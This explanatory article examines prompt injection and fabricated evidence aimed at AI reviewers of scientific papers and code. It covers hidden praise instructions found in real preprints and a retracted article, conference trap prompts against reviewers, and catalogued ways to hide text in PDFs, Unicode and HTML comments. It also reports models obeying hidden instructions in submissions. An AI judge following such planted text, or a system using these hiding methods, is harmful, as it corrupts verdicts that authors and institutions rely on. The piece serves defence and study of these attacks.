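# Prompt injection and fabricated evidence against AI systems that judge papers and code

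## What does it mean to attack an AI judge through a submission?

An AI judge is a language model, or a system that runs on one, that scores, accepts, rejects or checks submitted work. An AI reviewer judges scientific papers. An AI code reviewer judges changes to software, which usually arrive as pull requests containing the proposed code and a description by its author. In both cases, the person who wants a good verdict also writes most of what the judge reads. In an attack through a submission, the submitter exploits this by altering the text, the code or the material around it to get a better verdict than the work deserves.

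Authors have already tried this. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) reports that in June 2025 several public preprints turned out to contain hidden text asking AI reviewers for praise.

### How much reviewing AI already does

The largest official use of AI reviewers in science so far was at AAAI-26, a major 2026 AI conference. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that all 22,977 papers in full review received one labelled AI review and at least two human reviews. The AI reviews cost less than a dollar a paper and gave no score or recommendation. Only 13.8% of the committee members who answered a survey said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. More such use seems likely. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than strong human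 ones on every measure they could construct.

Unofficial use is harder to count. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models at all and allowed others to use them for limited help, such as understanding a paper or polishing prose. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, then surveyed 1,486 reviewers and senior committee members anonymously. Among reviewers, 22.5% of those under the ban reported using a model, compared with 91.5% of those under the permissive policy. The permissive policy still prohibited using a model to assess a paper's quality, list its weaknesses or draft the review. Of the reviewers under that policy, 36.5% admitted to at least one prohibited use.

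Other figures on papers come from organizations with a stake in them. The publisher Frontiers surveyed 1,645 researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers used AI tools, but only about 19% used them to evaluate methods, statistics or experimental design, according to News Ghana's *Artificial Intelligence Reshapes Scientific Peer Review as Adoption Surges*. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026) repeats an estimate from Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, that 21% of 75,800 reviews at another machine learning conference, ICLR 2026, were entirely AI-generated. In a weighted sample of reviews of ICML papers under the ban, the same software classed only 52.2% as human-written. Kim and colleagues point out that such detectors often mistake human reviews polished by a model for machine-written ones. Neither of these two figures therefore measures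 how often a model did the judging.

For code, nearly every figure comes from a vendor or a vendor's data. GitHub, a site where developers store and review code, sells Copilot code review. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, from March 2026, says the product accounts for more than one in five code reviews on the site and that over 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every pull request. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, a Japanese article on GitHub's annual report for 2026, says that use of AI-assisted code review grew by more than 90% in a year.

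*The Real Impact of AI Code Review Agents*, by Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering work, covers 400 companies between May and July 2025. Among those that used review agents, agents took part in 22% of the average company's code reviews. Harvard researchers later used Jellyfish's data on more than 700 companies. According to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*, they found that 80% used some AI review tool by March 2026 and that agents wrote 23.3% of review comments. The 22% counts reviews and the 23.3% counts comments, so the two figures can't show a trend. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and managers in which 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review code those same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey.

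### What the judge receives

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge as a function, R = P(X, C). X is the sample being judged. C is the evaluation context, which includes the operator's instructions, the criteria, and perhaps some worked examples or earlier conversation. R is the result, which may be a score, a label, a ranking or a written opinion. The operator writes C and the submitter writes X. An attacker tries to use X to do what only C should do, such as instruct the judge, or fills X with content that leads the judge to a wrong result even when it applies C faithfully.

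Real systems add several steps. The AAAI-26 reviewer gave the model each paper as a PDF and as plain text converted from it. The model then assessed the paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in five stages. At each stage, it received a new prompt along with the prompts and results from all earlier stages. Two stages had a code interpreter for trying out mathematics and snippets of code, and the significance stage had web search. Finally, the system drafted a review, criticised it and revised it. The criticism step checked the review for unsupported claims and inconsistencies with the paper. This is a sensible way to catch claims the model invented, but it doesn't detect fabrications in the paper itself.

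Code reviewers read more widely. Copilot's reads the surrounding repository and linked issues (the project's bug reports and requests) as well as the change. Since late 2026 it has also had several AI reviewers examine the same change and combined their findings, as Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) describes. In the two more expensive versions, another AI reviewer checks those findings and can open files outside the change. In GitHub's example, a reviewer warned that an app might crash when a product was missing, but another file showed that the app already handled the case, which gave Copilot a reason to drop the warning. Checking other files in this way is good reviewing, but it also means that text elsewhere in the project can remove a criticism, and sometimes the submitter wrote that text too.

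### Why a sentence in a paper can act as an order

The notation P(X, C) has two slots, but a language model takes in all its text as a single sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of words, and predicts what comes next. That sequence contains the operator's instructions, the paper, the search results and the model's own notes. Developers mark the parts with role labels and train the model to give some labels more authority than others. For instance, the model should treat text under the "tool" label as information, never as instructions.

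These labels are less reliable than one would hope. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to measure which role the model assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical web text under different labels, so that only the label could distinguish the classes. They then put an entire conversation, including the model's own reasoning, under the "user" label. The reasoning passages still registered as the model's own reasoning at 85% and as user text at 2%, which showed that style had outweighed the label. The confusion also predicted behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak a file, the success rate rose from 2% where the probes measured the least confusion to 70% where they measured the most.

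None of these experiments involved a reviewer. In a related test, plainly worded injected commands succeeded in 26% of runs on one model and in 0 to 2% on each of the others. So a model can treat a sentence in a submission as a command, but how often it does depends heavily on the model and the sentence.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed that with queries that formally separate commands from data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no equivalent fix may ever exist for language models, because they don't separate commands from data internally. In the article's example, a recruiter uses an AI system to score CVs, and one candidate's CV contains hidden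 text telling the system to approve it. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an outsider can trick it into using powers it holds on someone else's behalf, such as an AI judge's power to give a verdict.

The term prompt injection dates from 2022 and covers any text placed in a model's input so that the model follows the attacker's instructions. People at first pictured a user typing this text, but Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that the attacker need not be the user. In what they named indirect prompt injection, the instruction arrives inside a document that the model processes for someone else. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, which could be steered by text on a web page that was invisible to the person reading it. Their list of possible targets included automated spam filters, which are a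 simple kind of judge.

A submitter can count on the AI judge reading the submission, whereas an attacker who plants text on a web page has to hope that some system will retrieve it. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about police investigations, where the suspect controls the contents of the seized device and the examiner has to read them closely. In peer review and code review, the submitter likewise controls what the reviewer has to read, though most submitters are honest.

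### Three routes to a better verdict

Suppose a short paper presents a method for predicting which hospital patients will need to be readmitted. A competent reviewer would reject the paper because the authors tested the method on only one hospital's records, found an improvement over existing methods small enough to be luck, and left out the most obvious comparison.

The authors could add a sentence, perhaps in white type on a white page, asking any model that reads the paper for a favourable review. This is a hidden instruction if the model reads it but a human reader does not see it. They could instead change only the wording, for example by writing a more confident abstract, using more technical vocabulary, or adding a limitations section that sounds scrupulous but admits no important weakness. This may raise the score even though the new wording contains no instructions or false statements.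 They could also fabricate evidence, for example by adding a table of results from a second hospital where no study took place, or by citing a replication that does not exist.

Suppose a pull request changes the login code of a web application and also removes the check for expired sessions. The submitter could instruct the judge directly, with a code comment telling any automated reviewer to approve the change or skip the file. They could try to sway it through wording, by describing the change in the brisk tone of a long-standing maintainer as simplifying how sessions work, which is true but incomplete. Or they could fabricate evidence, by pasting in a log of passing tests that nobody ran or stating that a security scanner found nothing.

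Breitinger and colleagues draw the main distinction here, between altering the evidence, which can mislead any reader, and planting an instruction, which only a model will follow. The two need different defences. A filter that looks for instructions won't catch a false table. Looking up citations or rerunning tests would expose fabricated evidence, but wouldn't stop a sentence that orders the judge to approve.

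Wording is hard to classify as an attack, because every author writes to persuade and good writing deserves some credit. It makes sense to call wording an attack only when it raises the score without changing the substance, and even then the author may not have had an AI judge in mind. The routes of attack also overlap in practice. For example, a comment stating that the security team has approved the code is a fabricated claim, but it also hints at what the reviewer should do next.

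### What the submitter controls and knows

A threat model sets out what an attacker can do, knows and wants. A paper's author controls its text, layout, figures, references and any supplementary files, but not the reviewing prompt, the choice of model or how human reviewers interpret the result. A pull request's author controls the changed code, its comments, the description and often the tests. If the judge reads linked issues, the author may control some of those too.

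Breitinger and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge. An attacker may know only that some model might read the material, may know the type of system and its task, or may know the exact product, model, prompts and workflow. Attackers can sometimes guess what they don't know. A commercial product uses the same prompts for all its customers, so an attacker who guesses the product can study it offline, provided the version matches. Collu and colleagues assume an author who knows neither the model nor the reviewing prompt, but observe that both are easy to guess, because the prompt will ask for a review and a reviewer who wants to save effort will probably upload the PDF to a free, well-known chatbot. The AAAI-26 team has since published details of its prompts, which is good scientific practice but also helps attackers who expect a similar system next time.

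Whether the submitter can practise probably matters most. A fixed attack is written once and not adjusted to the judge, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the judge's answers or to a known defence. Conference authors get few official attempts, but they can run their paper through a public chatbot as often as they like. Code submitters are in an even better position to practise, since Copilot's reviewer comes with an ordinary paid subscription and they can try it on a private copy of the project. A judge that resists a fixed attack may therefore still be fooled by an author who spends a few hours adapting one.

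### How to measure whether an attack worked

The attack success rate is the share of the judge's correct verdicts that become wrong when the attack is added. For example, if a judge rejects 80 of 100 flawed papers without the attack, then accepts 24 of those 80 with it, the rate is 24 divided by 80, or 30%.

The attack success rate leaves out the 20 flawed papers that the judge accepted from the start, since it had those wrong already. If they stay accepted under attack, 44 of the 100 flawed papers get through, up from 20. A much worse judge might reject only 10 of the 100 and accept 3 of those 10 under attack. Its attack success rate is also 30%, but 93 flawed papers get through. Because the rate is the same for both judges, a study has to report accuracy without the attack next to it. It should also report accuracy on sound papers, because a judge that rejects everything would look accurate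 on flawed papers and impossible to fool.

The success count also has to be corrected for chance, because language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs. If 4 of the 80 rejections would have flipped on a second run without the attack, then some of the 24 successes are noise, and only a repeat run without the attack can show how many.

When the judge gives scores, the usual measure of an attack is the mean score change, which is each paper's score with the attack minus its score without it, averaged over all papers. A small trial by Collu and colleagues shows why the score without the attack is needed. They took two papers that a conference had rejected, inserted a hidden request for praise copied from a real preprint, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o review each version five times. The papers averaged 8.7 and 8 out of 10 with the hidden text, and 8.3 and 8 without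 it. The mean changes were therefore only 0.4 and zero, because the model gave these rejected papers high scores even without the attack.

The size of a change in score doesn't determine whether the verdict changes. If the acceptance threshold is 6, a paper raised from 3 to 5 is still rejected, while one raised from 5.8 to 6.1 is accepted.

Some AI judges give neither a score nor a verdict. To measure the effect of an attack on them, one would have to count the justified criticisms that disappear from the AAAI-26 reviewer's review, or the real bugs that a code reviewer fails to mention. Code reviewers also miss many bugs that nobody is trying to hide. Help Net Security reports that two leading models working together caught 66.2% of critical bugs in GitHub's own benchmark of 219 proposed changes.

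## What has turned up in real papers, and how have venues responded?

The practice appears to have spread from a suggestion on social media. In November 2024 Jonathan Lorraine, a researcher at the chip company Nvidia, proposed that authors put instructions for language models into their papers to avoid harsh AI reviews, according to the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante's article *Cientistas ocultam comandos de IA em artigos para obter boas avaliações*. In July 2025 the Japanese news organisation Nikkei reported hidden instructions in 17 preprints, papers posted publicly, often while a conference or journal is still reviewing them. Their authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science, according to Crouse (2025) in *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments*. Schneier (2025), in *Hiding Prompt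 Injections in Academic Papers*, called the practice an obvious extension of a trick that job applicants had already tried on software that sorts CVs.

### Four types of hidden instruction

Zhicheng Lin, a psychologist at Yonsei University, checked and extended Nikkei's count. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched for phrases typical of hidden prompts on 7 July 2025 and found 18 papers containing them, all on the preprint site arXiv. Lin sorted the instructions into four types. In ten papers, the authors only demanded a positive review, sometimes adding that the model should not mention weaknesses. In three, they told the model to recommend acceptance and supplied reasons, such as rigour and novelty. In two, they combined these demands. In the last three, they outlined the whole review, with four strengths to stress and a few trivial weaknesses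 to mention, such as minor formatting problems in the figures.

The outline is probably the hardest type of instruction for an editor to notice, because a review that follows it includes criticisms, all easy to fix, and so looks less odd than a page of pure praise. In one paper, the authors squeezed a 186-word instruction of this type into the space after a full stop.

Many of the instructions matched word for word, which Lin takes as a sign that authors shared them rather than each devising their own. Consistent with this, an anonymous author interviewed by the computer scientist Nil Mamano for *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, got the idea from a post on X. The copied lines may not have helped much, though. When Collu and colleagues tried one on a language model, the review it produced still listed weaknesses.

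### Two more papers in November 2026

In July 2025 Lin found no hidden instructions in published, peer-reviewed papers. In November 2026 a case came to light in the Taylor & Francis journal *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering*. The article's five authors, from Northeast Forestry University in China, had told any language model reading it to ignore its earlier instructions, write a positive review at once and avoid negative points. Readers spotted the instructions, and the story spread on LinkedIn.

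Taylor & Francis announced on 19 November that it had retracted the article. Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by journal after investigation* quotes the retraction notice. According to the notice, the text was in the data availability statement, where authors explain how others can get their data, and the authors confirmed that they had added it to the revised manuscript. They presumably did so after a round of review, and nobody removed it before publication.

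Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) covered the retraction together with a discovery by Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden who investigates suspect papers. Out of curiosity, Brown searched Google Scholar for typical injection phrases and found a preprint on SSRN, another preprint site, with a line of tiny type inside a figure, in exactly the same colour as the graph. Its authors wanted a balanced but ultimately favourable review, the same idea as the dictated outline in far fewer words.

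Brown's preprint and the retracted article are different papers. The preprint had the text in a figure, and its journal version doesn't contain it. The retracted article had the text in the data availability statement of its published version. Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026), which summarises the coverage, also describes the preprint as separate.

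### How common is it?

These discoveries don't show how common hidden instructions are. Lin calls the 18 papers a lower bound, and the true number is probably higher. A hidden instruction is useful only in the copy that reviewers get, and conferences and journals keep those copies private. Authors can delete the text before they post the paper elsewhere, as someone evidently did before Brown's preprint appeared in a journal.

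The known preprints came to light partly because of how arXiv works. The site encourages authors to upload the source files for their PDFs, and anyone can download these and read the white text. It also keeps every earlier version. In the papers Mamano looked at, authors had deleted the instructions from later versions, but the old versions were still available. The 18 papers therefore come mostly from people who forgot to remove the instructions before posting, or didn't know that they needed to.

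Lin and Brown both searched for familiar wording, so they could easily miss newly worded instructions. Lin's search of SSRN and three preprint sites for psychology, biology and medicine found nothing, but Brown's case later turned up on SSRN. Either the practice had spread in the meantime or Lin's search had missed it.

Conference organisers are better placed to count papers with hidden instructions because they hold the submitted files. ICML's organisers learned about the practice in 2025, after they had decided which papers to accept. Their preliminary investigation found a handful of cases among the accepted papers, according to ICML's *Publication Ethics*. This confirms that some authors submitted papers containing the instructions, which a preprint alone can't prove. It doesn't show that the instructions got any paper accepted, since ICML gave no matching figure for rejected papers.

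### Were the authors trying to catch lazy reviewers?

Some authors were apologetic when the story broke, and at least one planned to withdraw their paper. Others defended themselves. One called the hidden text a defence against "lazy reviewers" who shouldn't be using AI at all, according to *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in the Dutch university magazine Cursor. Mamano's interviewee compared the hidden text to hot sauce put in your lunch at work to catch whoever keeps stealing it, because it affects only people who break the rules.

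This came from a real grievance. The interviewee had previously had a paper rejected after what looked like a purely machine-written review. The other two reviewers leaned towards accepting, the suspected reviewer never answered follow-up questions, and the editors didn't assign a replacement. An author in that position has few ways to complain and no way to prove that a machine wrote the review.

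Lin replies that an honest trap would not benefit the person who sets it. For example, the authors could have told the model to review a different paper, which would have exposed the reviewer's use of AI without improving their own paper's chances of acceptance. All 18 papers instead contained instructions that benefited their authors.

I think this is right, and the hot sauce comparison helps show why. Hot sauce exposes the thief, but a hidden demand for praise produces a favourable review that looks like any other, and the author who receives it has no reason to report it. The lazy reviewer isn't caught, and the review harms other authors competing for the same places.

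Mamano asked the interviewee about neutral instructions, such as telling the model to give a risotto recipe. The interviewee hadn't considered this at the time and would do it now, but said that a reviewer who noticed the recipe would work around the trap. That objection is fair for recipes but doesn't apply to a covert marker, such as a made-up citation that the model includes in an otherwise normal review. Mamano suggests that a covert marker may be the most ethical option.

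The economist Joshua Gans makes a more careful case for tolerating some manipulation in *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (2025). In his model, a moderate chance of detection means that only authors of weak papers bother to cheat. A detected hidden instruction is then a sign that the paper is probably weak, which gives referees a reason to do some of their reviewing by hand. This benefit exists only while AI reviews are cheap but not accurate enough, and it disappears once their quality reaches an intermediate level. The model also offers little support to the authors who used the lazy-reviewer defence, because in it the cheats are the ones with weak papers.

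In the first version of the article, from July 2025, Lin called the practice a new form of research misconduct and thought the wording showed intent to manipulate. In the final version, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, Lin calls it a "questionable research practice", a lesser category, because some authors may have copied the text without much thought. Lin still holds that hiding a self-serving instruction breaches publication ethics whether or not it works.

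### What authors now risk

Conferences have been less forgiving. In a 2025 statement, ICML's organisers called a hidden instruction scientific misconduct if the author meant it to obtain a favourable review. They accepted that their reviewers weren't allowed to use language models, but compared the author to someone who offers a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take it. They still let the papers they had found stay in the programme, because the conference was about a week away and the authors had probably booked their travel. They contacted the authors and reported them to the conference's oversight committee and board.

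A major conference desk-rejected the paper by Mamano's interviewee, citing "scientific misconduct". A desk rejection is made without a decision on the paper's scientific merits. The conference had no explicit rule against hidden instructions at the time. The author had added them without consulting the co-authors, who learned of them only after the rejection.

Under ICML's current rules, co-authors in that position could lose much more. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids any attempt at prompt injection and allows the organisers to desk-reject all submissions by the same author, even if some of the paper's authors didn't know about the text. The organisers also keep a list of people who have broken the ethics rules and may share it with other conferences and journals that ask. The 2025 statement explicitly accepted hidden prompts that detect AI use by reviewers. But the current rule covers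 text inserted "with the intention to manipulate LLMs" and gives a favourable review only as an example, so an author who hides a prompt just to detect AI use would be taking a risk.

ICLR's 2026 policy treats hidden instructions in papers as a form of collusion. If an author inserts one and a reviewer's model produces a positive review as a result, the policy holds both the author and the reviewer accountable, since reviewers are responsible for whatever they submit. An author whose instruction has no effect has still attempted collusion, which violates the conference's code of ethics. The conference can reject the paper.

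Publishers' policies are more uneven. Those that Lin compared in July 2025 mainly cover what reviewers may do with AI. Elsevier and Cell Press prohibited its use in peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited help if the reviewer disclosed it. In an earlier survey that Lin cites, 46% of the top 100 medical journals explicitly prohibited AI in peer review, 32% allowed some use and 22% gave no guidance. For authors, the Taylor & Francis case now offers a precedent. The publisher retracted the article for breaching its editorial policies and did not claim in the notice that the data or results were wrong.

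### ICML sets a trap for its reviewers

ICML then adopted the same technique to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules, hiding an instruction in every paper submitted to its 2026 conference. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe the method in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). The organisers compiled a dictionary of 170,000 phrases, drew two at random for each paper, and added text to the PDF, invisible to a human reader, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. If a reviewer uploaded the PDF to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the phrases appeared in the review.

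The method builds on *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (2025), by Rao, Kumar, Lakkaraju and Shah. Its strength comes from drawing the pair at random. There are about 14.4 billion possible pairs (170,000 × 169,999 ÷ 2), so the chance that the organisers picked any particular pair for a given paper is about 1 in 14.4 billion.

The chance of wrongly accusing someone can be higher than that, because an honest review may contain several phrases from the dictionary. A review with ten of them contains 45 pairs, so the chance that one is the pair assigned to that paper is 45 in 14.4 billion, or about 1 in 320 million. If each of ICML's roughly 80,000 reviews contained ten dictionary phrases, the chance of even one coincidental match in the whole conference would be about 1 in 4,000. The organisers calculated a chance of 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000, counting only reviewers under the AI ban. It doesn't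 matter how common the phrases are in reviews generally, as long as the reviewer can't know which two the organisers drew.

A reviewer who spotted the hidden text might quote it to complain about it, which would also put both phrases in the review. So someone checked every flagged review by hand.

The trap flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. ICML requires most papers to have an author who reviews other submissions (Library Learning Space, 2026), and 398 of the 506 were reviewing in that role. The organisers deleted the flagged reviews and rejected the 497 papers attached to those 398 people, about 2% of all submissions. They also removed 51 reviewers who had more than half of their reviews flagged from the pool, and deleted all their reviews.

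Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the trap was easy to avoid and that people discussed it publicly for almost the entire review period. It mainly caught reviewers who uploaded the file and pasted the answer without much editing. Even then, the model might ignore the instruction, although most models followed it more than 80% of the time in tests shortly before the submission deadline. The count is therefore a lower bound. In Kim and colleagues' anonymous survey, 22.5% of ICML reviewers under the ban said they had used a model, and some of them will have used it in ways the trap could not detect.

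A flag shows that the reviewer used a model at some point while writing, which was enough to break the promise, but not that the review was bad or that a model did the judging. It is harder to say whether this justified rejecting a paper that may have had several other authors. The organisers answer that the reviewers had chosen the ban or said they would accept it.

### Reviewers at NeurIPS blame the authors

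NeurIPS, another large AI conference, tried something similar in 2026. It bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because that breaches confidentiality, and its organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out. Some honest reviewers found the hidden text and misinterpreted it, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

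Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, sometimes converts papers to Word documents when reviewing, which made some of the hidden text visible. Auer assumed the authors had planted it and initially rejected the paper. Auer withdrew the objection only after finding hidden text in a second paper, and a discussion on Reddit. Other reviewers may have made the same mistake and never discovered it. The NeurIPS committee said it was telling reviewers who asked about the text not to penalise individual papers, but this doesn't help reviewers who don't ask.

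Reviewers are confused because they had just learned from the 2025 news that hidden text in a paper means the author is cheating, and they can't tell who added the text. The organisers can, by comparing the reviewer's copy with the file the author uploaded, so a reviewer who finds hidden text should report it to them without changing the score. Conversely, reviewers who have learned that hidden text probably comes from the organisers may ignore a real attack.

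Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she was reviewing and in the review copy of her own. If the phrases were also the same in each paper, ICML's calculation would not apply, because it depends on a separate secret draw of phrases for each paper. The examples in The Transmitter are ordinary reviewing language, and the NeurIPS committee declined to discuss details, saying this would make the method less effective.

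The broader dispute is about trust. "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects," Auer wrote on LinkedIn. Atito argues that people blame reviewers too much because reviewers are the visible point of failure. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort and shared its method with NeurIPS, says researchers there gave it overwhelming support because they were tired of pasted AI reviews. Both reactions are believable, since a conscientious reviewer who finds a trap may feel accused, while an author who has received a pasted review may welcome the policy.

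### Traps need models that obey

Independent tests confirm that trap prompts can work, but the results vary widely. In *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026) ran 5,600 experiments on NeurIPS and ICLR manuscripts published before November 2022, before powerful chatbots were in wide public use. ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions in 78% of cases and Gemini in 86%. Instructions near the start of a paper had more influence than later ones. The study also finds that authors can use the same mechanism to seek praise and organisers can use it to mark AI-written reviews.

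In *IntraGuard*, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) designed trap prompts for organisers to use. They uploaded 120 papers from 12 conferences and journals to five commercial chatbots, two of them in two versions, through the web pages a reviewer would use. One kind of trap told the chatbot to refuse or display a warning, and the other told it to include certain phrases in the review. The best of their three embedding methods succeeded in 76% of cases with the first kind and 84% with the second.

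They also tested a method from the work by Rao and colleagues that had inspired ICML's technique. It got the phrases into only 16% of reviews, far below the 80% or more that ICML's organisers measured for most models. ICML's technique, which remains unpublished, was somewhat different, as were the wording and the chatbots. Some chatbots, for instance, discarded certain kinds of invisible text before it reached the model. With results this far apart, quoting any single success rate for trap prompts could be misleading.

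The choice of phrases also matters. Ma and colleagues used "In summary" and "Specifically" as their main pair, and found both in 0.05% of 90,034 reviews from ICLR 2026, or about 45 reviews. A conference that used this one pair throughout and punished every match could accuse dozens of innocent people. Longer phrases reduced the rate to 0.00%.

A determined reviewer can get around all of this. In a smaller test with 12 papers and one chatbot, rewording the finished review removed the phrases in most cases, and a more gradual conversation with the chatbot defeated every version of the trap. Ma and colleagues reply that most reviewers who outsource their work won't make the effort. ICML, a machine learning conference, caught 506 people even though the trap was public knowledge, which suggests that Ma and colleagues are at least partly right.

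Progress in the models is a more serious problem for organisers. Across the seven embedding methods that Ma and colleagues compared, ChatGPT included the requested phrases in an average of 57% of cases when running GPT-5.1 and 39% when running the newer GPT-5.2. For the best method, the rate fell from 100% to 42%. The chatbot's answers showed that the rates fell because the newer model more often identified the hidden text as malicious and refused to follow it.

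That is an improvement for security. A trap prompt and an author's demand for praise both reach the model as text in a document that the reviewer never meant as an instruction, so a model that reliably ignores one will tend to ignore the other. Developers could try to make an exception for notices from conference organisers, but authors would then have a strong incentive to forge them.

In each of the 795 flagged reviews at ICML, as far as anyone can tell, a model chosen by a real reviewer followed an instruction hidden in a real submission. The instruction was harmless, and a model that will insert a phrase may still refuse to praise a bad paper. But those reviewers had given whoever controlled the PDF some influence over their reviews, apparently without noticing.

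Ma and colleagues propose that organisers keep rewording their traps as models change. Conferences would then be searching for hidden text that gets past a model's defences, which dishonest authors also want to find. Ma and colleagues have published their code, so both groups can use it.

For 2026, ICLR chose a method that would still work if every model ignored hidden text. ICLR (2026) ran two AI-text detectors on all its reviews and told area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee groups of papers, which ones both detectors had classed as entirely machine-written. Because such detectors make mistakes, the area chairs treated a flag as only one sign of a poor review, and reviewers lost their place in the pool only after repeated low-quality reviews. The method can't come close to ICML's error rate of 1 in 10,000.

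## How is text hidden from human readers, and can screening find it?

Authors' hidden demands for praise and the conferences' traps both depend on how a PDF stores text. To draw a page, a PDF viewer follows instructions such as "draw shape 82 of this font here". To search or copy the text, software uses a separate table in the file to look up which letter shape 82 stands for. A person sees the drawn shapes, but a language model often receives the letters from the table, because many services convert an uploaded PDF to text before the model reads it.

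Liu and Ming (2026) point out in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that the PDF standard doesn't require the text drawn on a page to match the text that software extracts. The standard predates language models, and the separate text information has honest uses, such as searching, copying and reading aloud to blind people. Liu and Ming found 25 ways to make the drawn and extracted text differ. Each of the 16 PDF-processing programs they tested passed on altered text in at least nine of the 25 cases. They also sent test documents to seven commercial AI services, which treated text that wasn't on the page as part of the document in 12 to 21 cases. The planted text consisted of ordinary claims, so the tests measured what reaches a model, not whether it would obey an instruction.

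Vulnerability depended more on the software in front of the model than on the model itself. GPT-5.4 was vulnerable to 21 of the 25 methods through OpenAI's own API and to 17 through Microsoft's cloud. Three Anthropic models of very different ability were all vulnerable to the same 15.

### White, tiny and misplaced text

The simplest method is white type on a white page, or type too small to notice. A person sees blank space or at most a speck. Text extraction usually returns the hidden words like any others, because plain text doesn't record colour or size. Software that reads an image of the page usually misses them.

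*Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) tested whether software picks up hidden text by putting a visible, white or tiny sentence above a paper's title. ChatGPT and PyMuPDF, a common text-extraction program, picked up all three. Mistral's document reader picked up all three when given the PDF, but only the visible sentence when given an image of the page. Google's Gemini website also picked up only the visible sentence, apparently because it works from images.

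*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) lists several ways to hide text. An author can put it beyond the edge of the page, under a picture or on a layer that is switched off, or can make it fully transparent. A person can't see the text in any of these cases, but extraction programs differ in what they return. For example, some skip text on a switched-off layer and others include it.

Reading a page as an image doesn't fully protect against hidden text, because character recognition software can read text too faint for people to see. Murray found that one such program could read type in almost exactly the colour of the page, and had to blur low-contrast areas first so that the program would miss what a person would miss. An AI judge that works from page images might therefore read very faint text.

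### Text inside figures

The preprint that Nick Brown found had its line of tiny type inside a figure. Text extraction returns such a line along with the axis labels if the file stores the figure's labels as text, as it often does for charts from plotting software. If the figure is a pixel image, extraction returns nothing from it, and only a system that processes the image could read the line.

In the second case, extracting the text protects the judge and reading the image exposes it to the injection, which is the reverse of the usual advice. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) warns that detectors, too, may miss hidden content if they inspect only the stored text or only the pixels.

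### Invisible Unicode characters

Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes many characters with no visible shape. They control things like the direction of writing or how neighbouring letters join. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) reports that 130 of the 235 control and format characters tested were invisible in a terminal, a text document and a data file. Other programs may display some of them.

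A string of these characters can encode a message within a sentence that looks ordinary to a person. The model receives the characters along with the visible text. It doesn't receive them if it reads an image of the page instead, or if a cleaning step deletes them from the text first.

Models rarely act on such messages unaided. Graves (2026), in *Reverse CAPTCHA*, gave five models trivia questions, each containing an invisible instruction to give a different answer. When the models couldn't run code and had no hint that a message was there, they followed the instruction at most 1.1% of the time. When they could run code, which lets them decode the message, the rate was 0 to 11%. It approached 100% for some models that could run code and also had decoding hints in their operating instructions. A submitter doesn't normally write an AI judge's operating instructions, so the lower rates are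 more relevant to AI judges.

### Comments in web pages and source files

HTML comments are notes in a web page's markup that browsers don't display. GitHub descriptions and discussions can contain them too. A maintainer who reads a pull request on the website doesn't see them, but an AI agent that fetches the raw text does. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Lie*, recommend either removing such comments before the model reads the text or showing people the raw text the model gets.

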